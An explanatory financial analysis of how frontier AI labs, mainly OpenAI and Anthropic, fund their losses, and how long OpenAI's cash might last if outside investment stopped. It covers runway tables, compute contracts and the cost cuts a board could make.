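# What happens to a loss-making frontier AI lab if private funding dries up

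## Which frontier labs depend on outside money, and what would it mean for that money to stop?

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Building and running these models costs billions of dollars a year, and sales do not always cover it. Investors and lenders pay the difference at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, which have all lost more money than they have made (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*).

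If its outside funders stopped paying, a lab would have to shrink, find someone else to fund it, or close. No lab the size of today's frontier labs has yet gone through this. The evidence comes from contracts, bankruptcy law, reported finances and the failures of other kinds of company, and a fair amount of the analysis is inference. OpenAI is the natural example because, in late 2026, it is the largest loss-making lab still privately held and is having trouble filling a funding round.

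### What a lab sells and what it pays for

A frontier lab sells the use of its models. Consumers pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, and OpenAI also sells advertising. Business customers often pay by the amount of work the model does, as they do for electricity. These metered sales grow quickly when a model is popular, and they can shrink just as quickly. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that metered sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of the company's revenue comes with no long-term commitment from customers.

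The largest cost is computing power, or compute. A lab needs it for training, which means running many thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce a new model, and for serving, which means running the finished model to answer customers' requests. Anthropic had operating expenses of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Franzen's breakdown puts $8.95 billion of that under computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion under staff, and $3.17 billion under sales, marketing and partnerships. The computing figure combines training and serving, although the difference between them matters in a crisis. A lab can stop training its next model and keep its customers for a while, but it loses its revenue if it stops serving them.

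Labs secure most of this capacity through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or rent computing power over several years, often payable whether or not the lab uses it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and spread over the next two decades. Ortutay put the amount due within twelve months at $70 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. A full year at that pace would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the compute bill alone, so the company is betting on growth.

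Shorter contracts would let a lab cut its spending sooner, but they cost more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter and told investors it was paying significantly more than for comparable capacity under its multi-year deals.

### Burn, loss and annualised revenue

Press reports about AI companies mix several measures of financial health, which can conflict. For example, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) lists a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and positive operating cash flow of $3.9 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

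Operating loss is the amount by which the expenses of running the business exceed its revenue. Net loss also includes financing items, which in Anthropic's case were far larger than everything else. The company had issued convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed to noteholders became more valuable, and accounting rules required it to record the $72.4 billion increase as an expense. Anthropic therefore reported one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history mainly because its valuation had risen.

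Cash burn is the cash that a company spends in a period beyond what it takes in, before any new funding. It can be higher or lower than the operating loss. Paying staff in shares adds to the loss but uses no cash. Buying a building full of chips uses a lot of cash at once, but the accounts spread the expense over years. Payment dates also affect cash burn, and Anthropic attributed part of its improved cash flow to when customers paid it and when it paid its suppliers. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

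For a lab that has lost its funding, burn is the measure that counts, because a company fails when it cannot pay a bill. Dividing the cash on hand by the burn gives the runway:

runway in years = cash on hand ÷ cash burn per year

A lab with $60 billion that burns $20 billion a year has a three-year runway if its burn stays constant. That is a weak assumption for a company whose commitments grow every year and whose customers may leave when they hear it is in trouble.

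Annualised revenue, or the revenue run rate, is the least precise of these numbers. A company calculates it by taking its sales over a short period and extending them to twelve months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, explained that the period might be a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its own figure. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion. Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, and it expects about $35 billion for the whole of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. All three figures can be right, because a growing company's latest month, when annualised, exceeds its revenue for the year. Anthropic had a similar gap in the summer. It reported a run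 rate above $65 billion for July, after second-quarter revenue of a little over $11.5 billion, or $46 billion a year, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Its third-quarter revenue then came in close to the July pace. A run rate can turn out to be a fair forecast, but it is not cash that a lab can use to pay suppliers.

### Where the money comes from

Most labs first raise money by selling shares privately. A group of investors agrees on a valuation and buys new shares at that valuation. If it is lower than at the previous sale, the sale is called a down round. Earlier shareholders are diluted, and staff learn that their own shares have lost value.

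Some of the largest buyers of these shares are also the labs' suppliers. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, which rents out computing power, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The money came with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing capacity, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Nearly three quarters of the total came from companies that sell to OpenAI. Anthropic has similar ties. Google and Amazon signed agreements to buy its notes, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

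A supplier that invests in a lab has a reason to keep it alive that an ordinary fund lacks, because the lab is also a good customer. But the supplier's own business depends on demand for AI, so it may be short of money or unwilling to risk it when the lab most needs funding.

Loans are a smaller source of money so far. Before it went public, Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt, which it called "substantial". OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, but Dina reported that it also plans to use the debt markets. Ortutay found that borrowing had become more expensive for the whole sector, partly because lenders fear that AI companies have taken on too much debt with no clear path to profit.

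The stock market can supply more outside money than any other source. A company enters it through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Afterwards, it can sell more shares without persuading large investors one by one, as long as the public still wants to buy them.

### Which developers depend on it

Google and Meta depend least on outside money because both fund their models from large, profitable advertising businesses. Management at either company could still cut its AI team's budget, but a failed funding round elsewhere would not force it to.

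xAI sits in a less comfortable position. SpaceX covers its losses, and SpaceX raised about $75 billion in its own IPO in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The parent also has rockets and satellites to sell, so xAI would not stand alone before its creditors, but part of the money behind it came recently from the same stock market on which Anthropic relies.

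Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest IPO on record. It sold shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had hoped for. The offering raised $81 billion from the sale of 980 million shares. Existing holders sold about 24 million of those, leaving roughly $79 billion for the company before fees. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Reports of the price since then are hard to reconcile. Dina, citing the *Financial Times*, reported a value of $1.4 trillion on December 2, below the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Forlini reported that the shares were 45% above the offer price two days later.

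Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic still depends on outside money. It had raised $141.1 billion by the time it filed for its IPO, and on June 30 it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company has spent very little of its investors' money and is profitable. Three weeks later, Ortutay wrote that it would probably run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more soon. Mowshowitz is right about the past, although the third-quarter operating loss appeared after he wrote. Ortutay's concern is the company's commitments, and Anthropic's own forecast of continued losses supports it. With the IPO money, Anthropic could probably go without new private funding for longer than any other independent lab, provided that its revenue holds up.

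OpenAI has no such listing yet. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and the company now aims to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it is asking private investors for up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it expected. Even the reduced valuation is far above February's $730 billion, so investors are resisting a steep increase, and OpenAI is still some way from a forced down round. It also has about $130 billion in cash, by one insider's account, and is expected to burn $45 billion in 2026.

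Smaller private labs live on investors' money in the same way, with far smaller bills.

### Three ways for the money to stop

In a single-lab closure, investors refuse one lab while its rivals can still raise money. Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, argued in January that this could happen to OpenAI even if AI as a whole succeeds wildly, and pointed to Yahoo and BlackBerry as early leaders that lost their markets while those markets kept growing. A mild version occurred in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares while OpenAI struggled to place $20 billion. An investor in both companies told the *Financial Times*, speaking of their valuations, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." If a lab failed in this way, healthy rivals and rich technology companies would probably take on its staff, customers and models quickly.

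In a sector-wide closure, investors and lenders withdraw from AI developers in general. There were hints of this too. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing power for AI, fell more than 30% in October as investors compared the sector's spending with its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Ortutay noted that several technology companies had recently dropped plans to go public. In a closure like this, the other independent labs would be in trouble at the same time, so the likely buyers would be companies that make their profits outside AI.

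In a general credit crisis, as in the autumn of 2008, money becomes scarce for nearly all companies. Potential buyers of a lab would be conserving their own cash, so only the government would have ample money.

Smith thought that if OpenAI failed, American AI investment could fall temporarily and without good reason. On December 4, when reports of OpenAI's stalled revenue came out, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%. Nvidia also had a scandal that week, so this is only weak evidence that investors treat OpenAI's troubles as news about its suppliers.

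### What a board would try, and in what order

No lab has published a plan for running out of money, so the steps below are in the order a company in distress usually takes them, starting with those that leave its directors in control.

1. Cut. The lab delays training runs, freezes hiring, drops products and asks suppliers to postpone or shrink its compute commitments. A board can start on most of this within days and without outside consent, except where it needs to change a contract.
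2. Borrow. The lab takes loans against its revenue or assets, or accepts new money on harsh terms, including a down round. Investors who specialise in distressed debt, meaning the debts of companies that may be unable to repay them, become interested at this stage.
3. Sell. A larger company buys the lab outright, or makes a licence-and-hire deal, in which it licenses the technology and hires most of the team without buying the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns, so their boards have some legal room to turn down the highest bidder.
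4. File for bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law a company keeps operating while it reorganises its debts or sells itself under a court's supervision.
5. Be rescued. The government lends money, takes a stake or offers a backstop, which is a promise to cover losses or guarantee loans if private money fails.

A rescue is listed last because a board cannot order one, but it may not happen last. A government that feared the effects of a bankruptcy would want to act before the filing, and a supplier with billions invested in the lab might step in even earlier.

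## How long could the lab last?

If OpenAI received no new money after 2026, its own forecasts imply that it would run out of cash in the first half of 2029. If its sales also stopped growing, it would run out in about autumn 2028. Both estimates rest on figures that leaked to the press or OpenAI gave to reporters, because the company publishes no accounts. Modest changes in the assumptions move the dates by several months.

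### How much of the $130 billion is cash?

The insider who told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet did not say what form the money takes. OpenAI says its cash exceeded $130 billion at the end of September, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Sources of the news site The Information put the figure at more than $100 billion on the same date, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). The two figures could both be correct, but a $30 billion difference would cover eight months of spending at the 2026 rate.

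OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would explain the gap between the two cash figures. The larger figure may include short-term investments, which Anthropic adds to its cash when it reports its reserves. It may instead include money investors have promised but not yet paid. The largest known promise of this kind is Amazon's. OpenAI's funding round in the spring of 2026 grew to $122 billion, but Amazon will pay about $35 billion of that only if OpenAI goes public or achieves artificial general intelligence, according to heise's *Record Funding*. The similarity between that sum and the gap is probably a coincidence, since companies do not normally count a conditional promise as cash, and OpenAI called the $130 billion cash.

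Amazon's promise would be worth little in a funding crisis, because a lab that private investors had abandoned would probably struggle to sell shares to the public too. Amazon would then owe nothing unless the lab met the other condition. OpenAI also had an unused bank credit line of $4.7 billion in the spring, enough for about five weeks.

The $130 billion figure is from September, so it needs updating. OpenAI was expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 but burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves an average of almost $14 billion for each of the other three. Spending sped up in the second half, so OpenAI could burn $14 billion to $20 billion in the fourth quarter. Investors paid in $11 billion in November. OpenAI would end the year with $121 billion to $127 billion, or up to $9 billion more if it fills its current funding round. For a calculation this rough, $130 billion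 is a fair starting point for January 2027.

### What OpenAI spends and what it has promised to spend

OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it forecast that it would burn $25 billion that year, and by December it had raised the forecast to $45 billion and expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Over the same months, its revenue forecast for 2026 rose by only about $5 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The company is paying for computing power, its own chip, called Jalapeño, and a consumer device. It also serves hundreds of millions of free ChatGPT users.

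In 2025 OpenAI's cash burn was much smaller than its loss. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reports that leaked accounts showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, but had not seen the documents and was wary of them. In 2026 the burn seems to be larger than the loss. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) gives operating losses of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third, both before share-based pay, which was another $2.6 billion in the third. OpenAI's forecast implies that it will burn about $41 billion between April and December. That is more than its operating losses would explain, unless the fourth-quarter loss is nearly double the third-quarter one. Paying suppliers in advance or buying equipment could account for the difference, but OpenAI has not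 said where the money went.

Most of what OpenAI has promised to pay does not count as debt. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no loans on March 31 and spent just $46 million on buildings and equipment in the first quarter, less than the software company Salesforce. OpenAI also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly long contracts to rent data centres and chips. Accountants generally record a bill under such a contract only as the supplier delivers the service, so the balance sheet leaves out most of these commitments.

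Later reports put the total at about $750 billion through 2030. 박 describes this as signed commitments, while 金融界 describes it as spending that OpenAI plans. In a crisis, a company can drop a plan without paying anything, but it has to negotiate its way out of a contract. Spread over the five years from 2026, $750 billion averages $150 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. The payments probably start lower and grow.

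The largest estimate comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. The company forecast spending about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, compared with the target of roughly $600 billion it had given investors in February. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautioned that the July figure may cover more kinds of spending. OpenAI also forecast cash burn (negative free cash flow) of $278 billion over the five years, down from about $305 billion in its May forecast. According to Stan, the projected burn could fall while projected spending rose because partners finance much of the construction.

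OpenAI expects customers to cover most of the rest, with revenue reaching $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate from the $105 billion forecast for 2027, the five-year total would be around $880 billion, about as much as the computing bill. The $278 billion burn is therefore the difference between two huge, uncertain numbers. If revenue fell 10% short throughout and OpenAI didn't cut spending, the burn would rise by almost a third.

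### The runway

On OpenAI's forecasts, the calculation goes as follows:

- Cash at the end of 2027: $130 billion − $40 billion = $90 billion.
- Burn from 2028 to 2030: $278 billion − $45 billion − $40 billion = $193 billion, or about $64 billion a year.
- Time until the cash is gone: $90 billion ÷ $64 billion = 1.4 years, which ends in about May 2029.
- Shortfall by the end of 2030: $193 billion − $90 billion = $103 billion.

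This estimate combines figures from different dates. The cash figure is from September, the burn for 2026 and 2027 is from December, and the five-year total is from July, when OpenAI may still have expected to burn much less in 2026. If the July total included only the $25 billion forecast in February for 2026, the later years would account for $213 billion of the burn, the shortfall would grow to $123 billion, and the cash would run out in about April 2029 instead of May.

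Spreading the cash burn evenly over the last three years is also a guess. If OpenAI burned $80 billion in 2028 and less each year after, as its revenue caught up, it would run out of cash around the end of February 2029.

The bigger doubt concerns revenue. OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion has not grown since the end of September. To take in $105 billion over the whole of 2027, it would have to bring that rate to somewhere between $160 billion and $190 billion by the end of the year, depending on whether growth is linear or compounding. A weak-sales case in which the run rate stays flat and 2027 brings in $50 billion looks like this:

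- Lost revenue: $105 billion − $50 billion = $55 billion.
- Costs saved because customers use less: 40% of $55 billion = $22 billion.
- Burn in 2027: $40 billion + $55 billion − $22 billion = $73 billion.
- Cash at the end of 2027: $130 billion − $73 billion = $57 billion.
- Time left at the same burn: $57 billion ÷ $73 billion = 0.8 years, which ends in about October 2028.

The 40% saving is an assumption. Serving fewer requests saves money, but OpenAI would still owe rent on the capacity it has already committed to. With no savings, the cash would run out in May 2028, and with savings of 70%, in about April 2029. A burn of $73 billion is far above the forecast of $40 billion, but OpenAI overshot its February forecast for 2026 by 80%, and the same overshoot in 2027 would bring the burn to $72 billion.

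Both cases get worse if OpenAI can spend only $100 billion rather than $130 billion, either because the lower cash figure is correct or because it has to keep a reserve.

| Case | Usable cash, January 2027 | Burn in 2027 | Yearly burn after 2027 | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecasts | $130 billion | $40 billion | $64 billion | May 2029 |
| OpenAI's forecasts, less usable cash | $100 billion | $40 billion | $64 billion | December 2028 |
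| Weak sales | $130 billion | $73 billion | $73 billion | October 2028 |
| Weak sales, less usable cash | $100 billion | $73 billion | $73 billion | May 2028 |

None of these cases includes deliberate cuts, but a board that saw funding stop would not keep spending as planned for two years. The table shows how much time the board would have to act.

### The autumn 2026 funding round

In late October OpenAI cut the valuation for its current funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that it had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments while AI shares were falling. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 12% of its value on October 29, and the Nasdaq stock index fell 2.9% the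 next day, OpenAI's deadline for commitments.

OpenAI's expected backers included Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, but the largest were likely to be investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX. The deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Investors wired $11 billion on November 6, and OpenAI hoped for up to $9 billion more in the following weeks, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At the start of December, OpenAI was still looking for the remainder and had given investors more time.

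OpenAI had wanted to finish raising money before Anthropic listed, because the two companies draw on similar investors. Anthropic listed first and raised nearly $120 billion from its IPO and a concurrent private share sale. Investors could now compare the two companies directly, and Anthropic had 1.7 times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and a small fraction of its operating loss. One investor in both told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO, according to 虎嗅网. Two others said that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved quickly, according to Dina.

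OpenAI responded by telling the *Financial Times* that its run rate had risen more than 70% in the third quarter, that the part from business customers had doubled, and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, almost 100 million of them paying. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that its $130 billion of cash allowed it to plan for long-term growth. The point about cash is convincing for the next year or so. The growth figures cover the third quarter, but investors were worried about the fourth.

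OpenAI could do without the money at stake in the autumn round. At its 2026 burn rate, the whole $20 billion would last a little over five months, and the $10 billion cut from the target would last less than three. But it could not do without the roughly $100 billion that its own forecasts leave unfunded by 2030, and investors who hesitate over $20 billion may not supply five times as much. OpenAI could probably raise far more, however, if it accepted a much lower valuation, so the round is weak evidence that it can't raise private money.

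### Earlier predictions that OpenAI would run out

In November 2025, HSBC analysts estimated that OpenAI would need to raise or earn another $207 billion by 2030. They expected cloud and infrastructure costs of $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030, and revenue of more than $213 billion in 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). They did not predict that OpenAI would fail to close the gap. They said it could add $194 billion of revenue by doubling the share of users who pay from 10% to 20%, and could also win more advertising or run its computing more efficiently. They thought borrowing might be the hardest route.

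A year later, HSBC's cost estimate looks close to OpenAI's own estimate of $856 billion, which covers a slightly different period. OpenAI forecasts higher revenue than HSBC does, at $350 billion for 2030. If OpenAI's latest user counts are comparable with HSBC's, the share of users who pay has not risen. It is about 8%, or 100 million out of 1.2 billion. But OpenAI has raised $98 billion, not counting Amazon's conditional $35 billion: $87 billion in the spring and $11 billion in November. Subtracting that from HSBC's $207 billion leaves $109 billion, close to the $103 billion shortfall in the runway calculation. The two results use different revenue forecasts, so the agreement is partly luck, but the order of magnitude still looks right.

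Sebastian Mallaby, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, went further. In a *New York Times* column in January 2026, he predicted that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027* summarises his reasoning. Investors can fund a great technology until it makes a profit, but OpenAI was spending money far faster than it earned it. Established companies such as Microsoft and Meta could rely on profits from their other businesses in the meantime. Most people used chatbots for free and would switch when theirs added advertisements or limits. Mallaby expected users to become less likely to switch once AI agents knew their preferences, but he thought OpenAI might not last that long. Even if it abandoned some of its spending promises and paid for others in shares, he thought the funding gap was too large to fill.

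Weeks later OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment. On its current forecasts it will still have about $110 billion in the middle of 2027, so Mallaby's prediction will almost certainly fail, even though OpenAI's spending has grown faster than he assumed. The projections behind his argument had its burn reaching $40 billion in 2028, and it passed that level in 2026.

Mallaby's date looks reasonable as a forecast of when OpenAI would have run out of cash if funding had stopped when he wrote. Assuming the spring's $87 billion had arrived by the end of September, OpenAI would have held $43 billion at that point without it, instead of $130 billion. After the fourth-quarter burn, and without November's $11 billion, it would have started 2027 with $23 billion to $29 billion. At $40 billion a year, that would have lasted until the summer of 2027, though OpenAI would no doubt have spent less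 if funding had stopped. Mallaby was wrong about what investors would do, which is harder to forecast than spending.

### Why trouble starts before the cash is gone

A company can fail with billions in the bank, because the people it deals with act on what they expect to happen to it. The analysis below is based on how distressed companies usually fare, since no supplier or lender is known to have made the demands described below of OpenAI.

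Suppliers normally deliver first and collect payment weeks later. A supplier that doubts its customer's ability to pay will ask for the money in advance, which drains the customer's cash even if it buys nothing extra. OpenAI's costs other than share-based pay ran at about $7 billion a month in the third quarter. If suppliers behind half of those costs went from collecting two months after delivery to collecting one month before it, OpenAI would have to pay three months of their bills at once, about $10.5 billion, which is nearly as much as it raised in November.

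Landlords and lenders can also ask for security. A data centre's owner may want a larger deposit or a guarantee from a stronger company. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a site in Ohio that OpenAI rents, according to 虎嗅网, and without such help OpenAI would have to set aside cash or pay more. Loan contracts often require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash. If its cash falls below that amount, the lender can refuse to lend more or demand early repayment, so in practice the borrower cannot spend that minimum. This hardly affects OpenAI while it has no significant debt, but it would if the company borrowed to extend its runway.

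OpenAI is more exposed than most companies because it has relied on other companies' credit to build its data centres. In early 2026 The Information observed that OpenAI had effectively funded them through the balance sheets of partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and that this approach might stop working or become very expensive. If those partners could no longer borrow on good terms, OpenAI would have to pay for more of the construction itself, and its burn would rise when it could least afford it.

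Accounting rules also mean that a lab could be in trouble before its cash runs out. In the United States, management must assess whether the company can pay its bills for a year after it issues its accounts, and must disclose any substantial doubt. On OpenAI's own forecasts, this would become a pressing concern in about May 2028, a year before the cash runs out. In the weak-sales case, it would become one in the autumn of 2027, only months after the company hopes to go public, and customers, suppliers and employees could read any disclosure.

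## What could it cut, and what would the cuts cost it?

A board could cancel most of a lab's projects within weeks, but under long contracts the lab would have to keep paying for much of the computing power those projects used. Research is the biggest item left to cut, but it also keeps customers from moving to a rival's newer model.

### Where the money goes

The most detailed breakdown of OpenAI's spending covers 2025 and comes from audited accounts that Zitron (2026) saw and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

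| Cost, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly serving users) | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 33.98 | 17.21 |

Half of the 2025 total went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion listed under research was most likely the cost of training models. No similar breakdown has come out for 2026, but total spending has grown a lot. Judging by its revenue and operating loss, OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the third quarter alone, including share-based pay.

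**Research and training.** OpenAI could halt a training run in a day. It could also ration its researchers' use of AI agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at public prices, 62% more than in September, according to 虎嗅网. But if OpenAI has already rented the chips, these cuts would free them for other uses without lowering the rent.

**Serving paying users** costs less when they use the product less, but revenue falls too. A lab can save some money by sending easy requests to smaller, cheaper models, though customers may notice.

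**Serving free users.** OpenAI could tighten the limits on ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users within days. Zitron's figures don't separate free users from paying ones, so the saving is unknown. Tighter limits could reduce advertising revenue and new subscriptions, because free users see the ads and some become subscribers.

Layoffs take a few months to save money, because of notice periods and severance pay. They also cut cash spending by less than they cut reported expenses, because OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares.

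**Marketing.** Advertising campaigns are probably the quickest real saving, since a company can stop buying them almost at once. OpenAI's sales and marketing costs grew fivefold in 2025 while its revenue grew three and a half times, so it may have room to cut.

**Side projects.** OpenAI could drop its planned consumer device with little effect on its current business. If it also dropped its chip, it would be more dependent on Nvidia's prices in later years. 杨 (2026), summarizing The Information's reporting in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, names hardware development and compute contracts as the main causes of the cash burn but gives no figure for the hardware.

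### Take-or-pay contracts

A take-or-pay contract requires a lab to pay for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. A lab that has promised $10 billion a year for a data centre but needs only half of it still owes the full amount, so each unit of computing it uses costs twice as much.

Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to it than it has committed to its suppliers. Many can leave with little or no notice, although *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. By the end of September, customers had signed contracts worth $13.8 billion in future revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. That is less than one quarter's sales and about 1.5% of Anthropic's own commitments.

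OpenAI has not published its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its spending is take-or-pay, or how much longer cuts would make its cash last. If research made up 56% of costs in the third quarter, as it did in 2025, OpenAI was spending about $53 billion a year on it. In the weak-sales case, OpenAI burns $73 billion a year and runs out of cash in October 2028. Halving research spending at the start of 2027 would make the cash last until about October 2029 if OpenAI kept the whole saving, but only until about March 2029 if contracts still made it pay half of what it cut. Both dates are probably a little late, because some research spending is share-based pay rather than cash, and because they assume that no customers leave.

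A lab that wants to escape a compute contract has four main options.

The lab could ask to delay taking the computing capacity. A supplier that hasn't started building may welcome this because it can postpone its own spending too, but one that has borrowed to buy the chips needs the rent to start on time.

The lab could rent its spare computing capacity to another company. There can be a market for this. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, a rival of its own AI division, for $15 billion a year, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, and Elon Musk said it was discussing similar deals with other companies. But SpaceX owned its data centres and was renting them out when computing power was scarce. A lab that rents its capacity would probably need the owner's consent to sublet it. By December 2026 The Information was reporting unsold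 servers and falling rental rates. If funding dried up across the sector, several labs would be trying to sublet at once, and the price could fall much further.

The lab could try to renegotiate with a supplier, offering to pay less or over a longer period. The supplier would compare the offer with what it would recover if the lab failed. Oracle, for example, has borrowed heavily to fulfil a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, so it has a strong reason to keep OpenAI in business. But its debt payments limit the discount it could afford.

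The lab could default by stopping payment. The supplier can then sue and cut off the computing capacity, including the machines that serve paying customers. Chapter 11 bankruptcy is more orderly. The lab can reject the contract, and the supplier joins the other creditors with a claim for damages.

Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic and SpaceX can each end their deal with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026), so Anthropic would owe less than $4 billion after giving notice. SpaceX could also end the deal and find another tenant if it began to doubt that Anthropic could pay.

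### How firm are OpenAI's compute plans?

OpenAI's public figures for computing have changed several times in a year. In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later OpenAI gave investors a much lower target and said it was moderating its plans. Stan calculated that by July its forecast was 43% above that target.

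| Date | Amount | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Commitments over eight years |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for compute spending by 2030 |
| March 2026 | About $665 billion | Purchase commitments, mostly for data centres and chips |
| Early 2026 | About $750 billion | Expected cost of compute deals through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Forecast for computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

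The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion was smaller than it looks, because the second figure covers fewer years. Spread evenly over eight years, the $1.4 trillion would have come to $875 billion in the first five, close to the July forecast. Spending would probably have started lower and grown, so the February target may still have been a real cut, but by July OpenAI had more than reversed it.

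The revisions suggest that OpenAI can change its targets easily. The March figure is more worrying in a funding crisis because it counts purchases the company had already committed to, and it was higher than the whole February target.

### Could a lab live off the models it already has?

People who defend the labs' finances often argue that a lab earns a profit on the models it sells and loses money only because it spends so much on developing the next ones. If funding stopped, they say, the lab could stop training and become profitable.

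The accounts partly support this. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Without any research spending, its 2025 operating loss would have been $1.7 billion instead of $20.9 billion, and cutting sales and marketing by less than a third would have eliminated that remaining loss. If it had cut only the computing it bought from Microsoft for research, it would still have lost $10.3 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would have roughly broken even without research spending, if research took the same share of costs as in 2025.

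Anthropic's case looks much stronger. Kahn reports that its cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, for a gross margin of 85%. PitchBook had earlier estimated 44% from data on computing costs. The margin depends on which computing counts as serving customers. Even if all of it did, Anthropic would have kept 45% of its revenue in the first half and 42% in the third quarter, before other direct costs.

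Kahn also says that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research. That can't be right, because its entire computing bill for the period was $8.95 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including staff. Without that spending, Anthropic's first-half operating loss of $693 million would have been a profit of about $9 billion.

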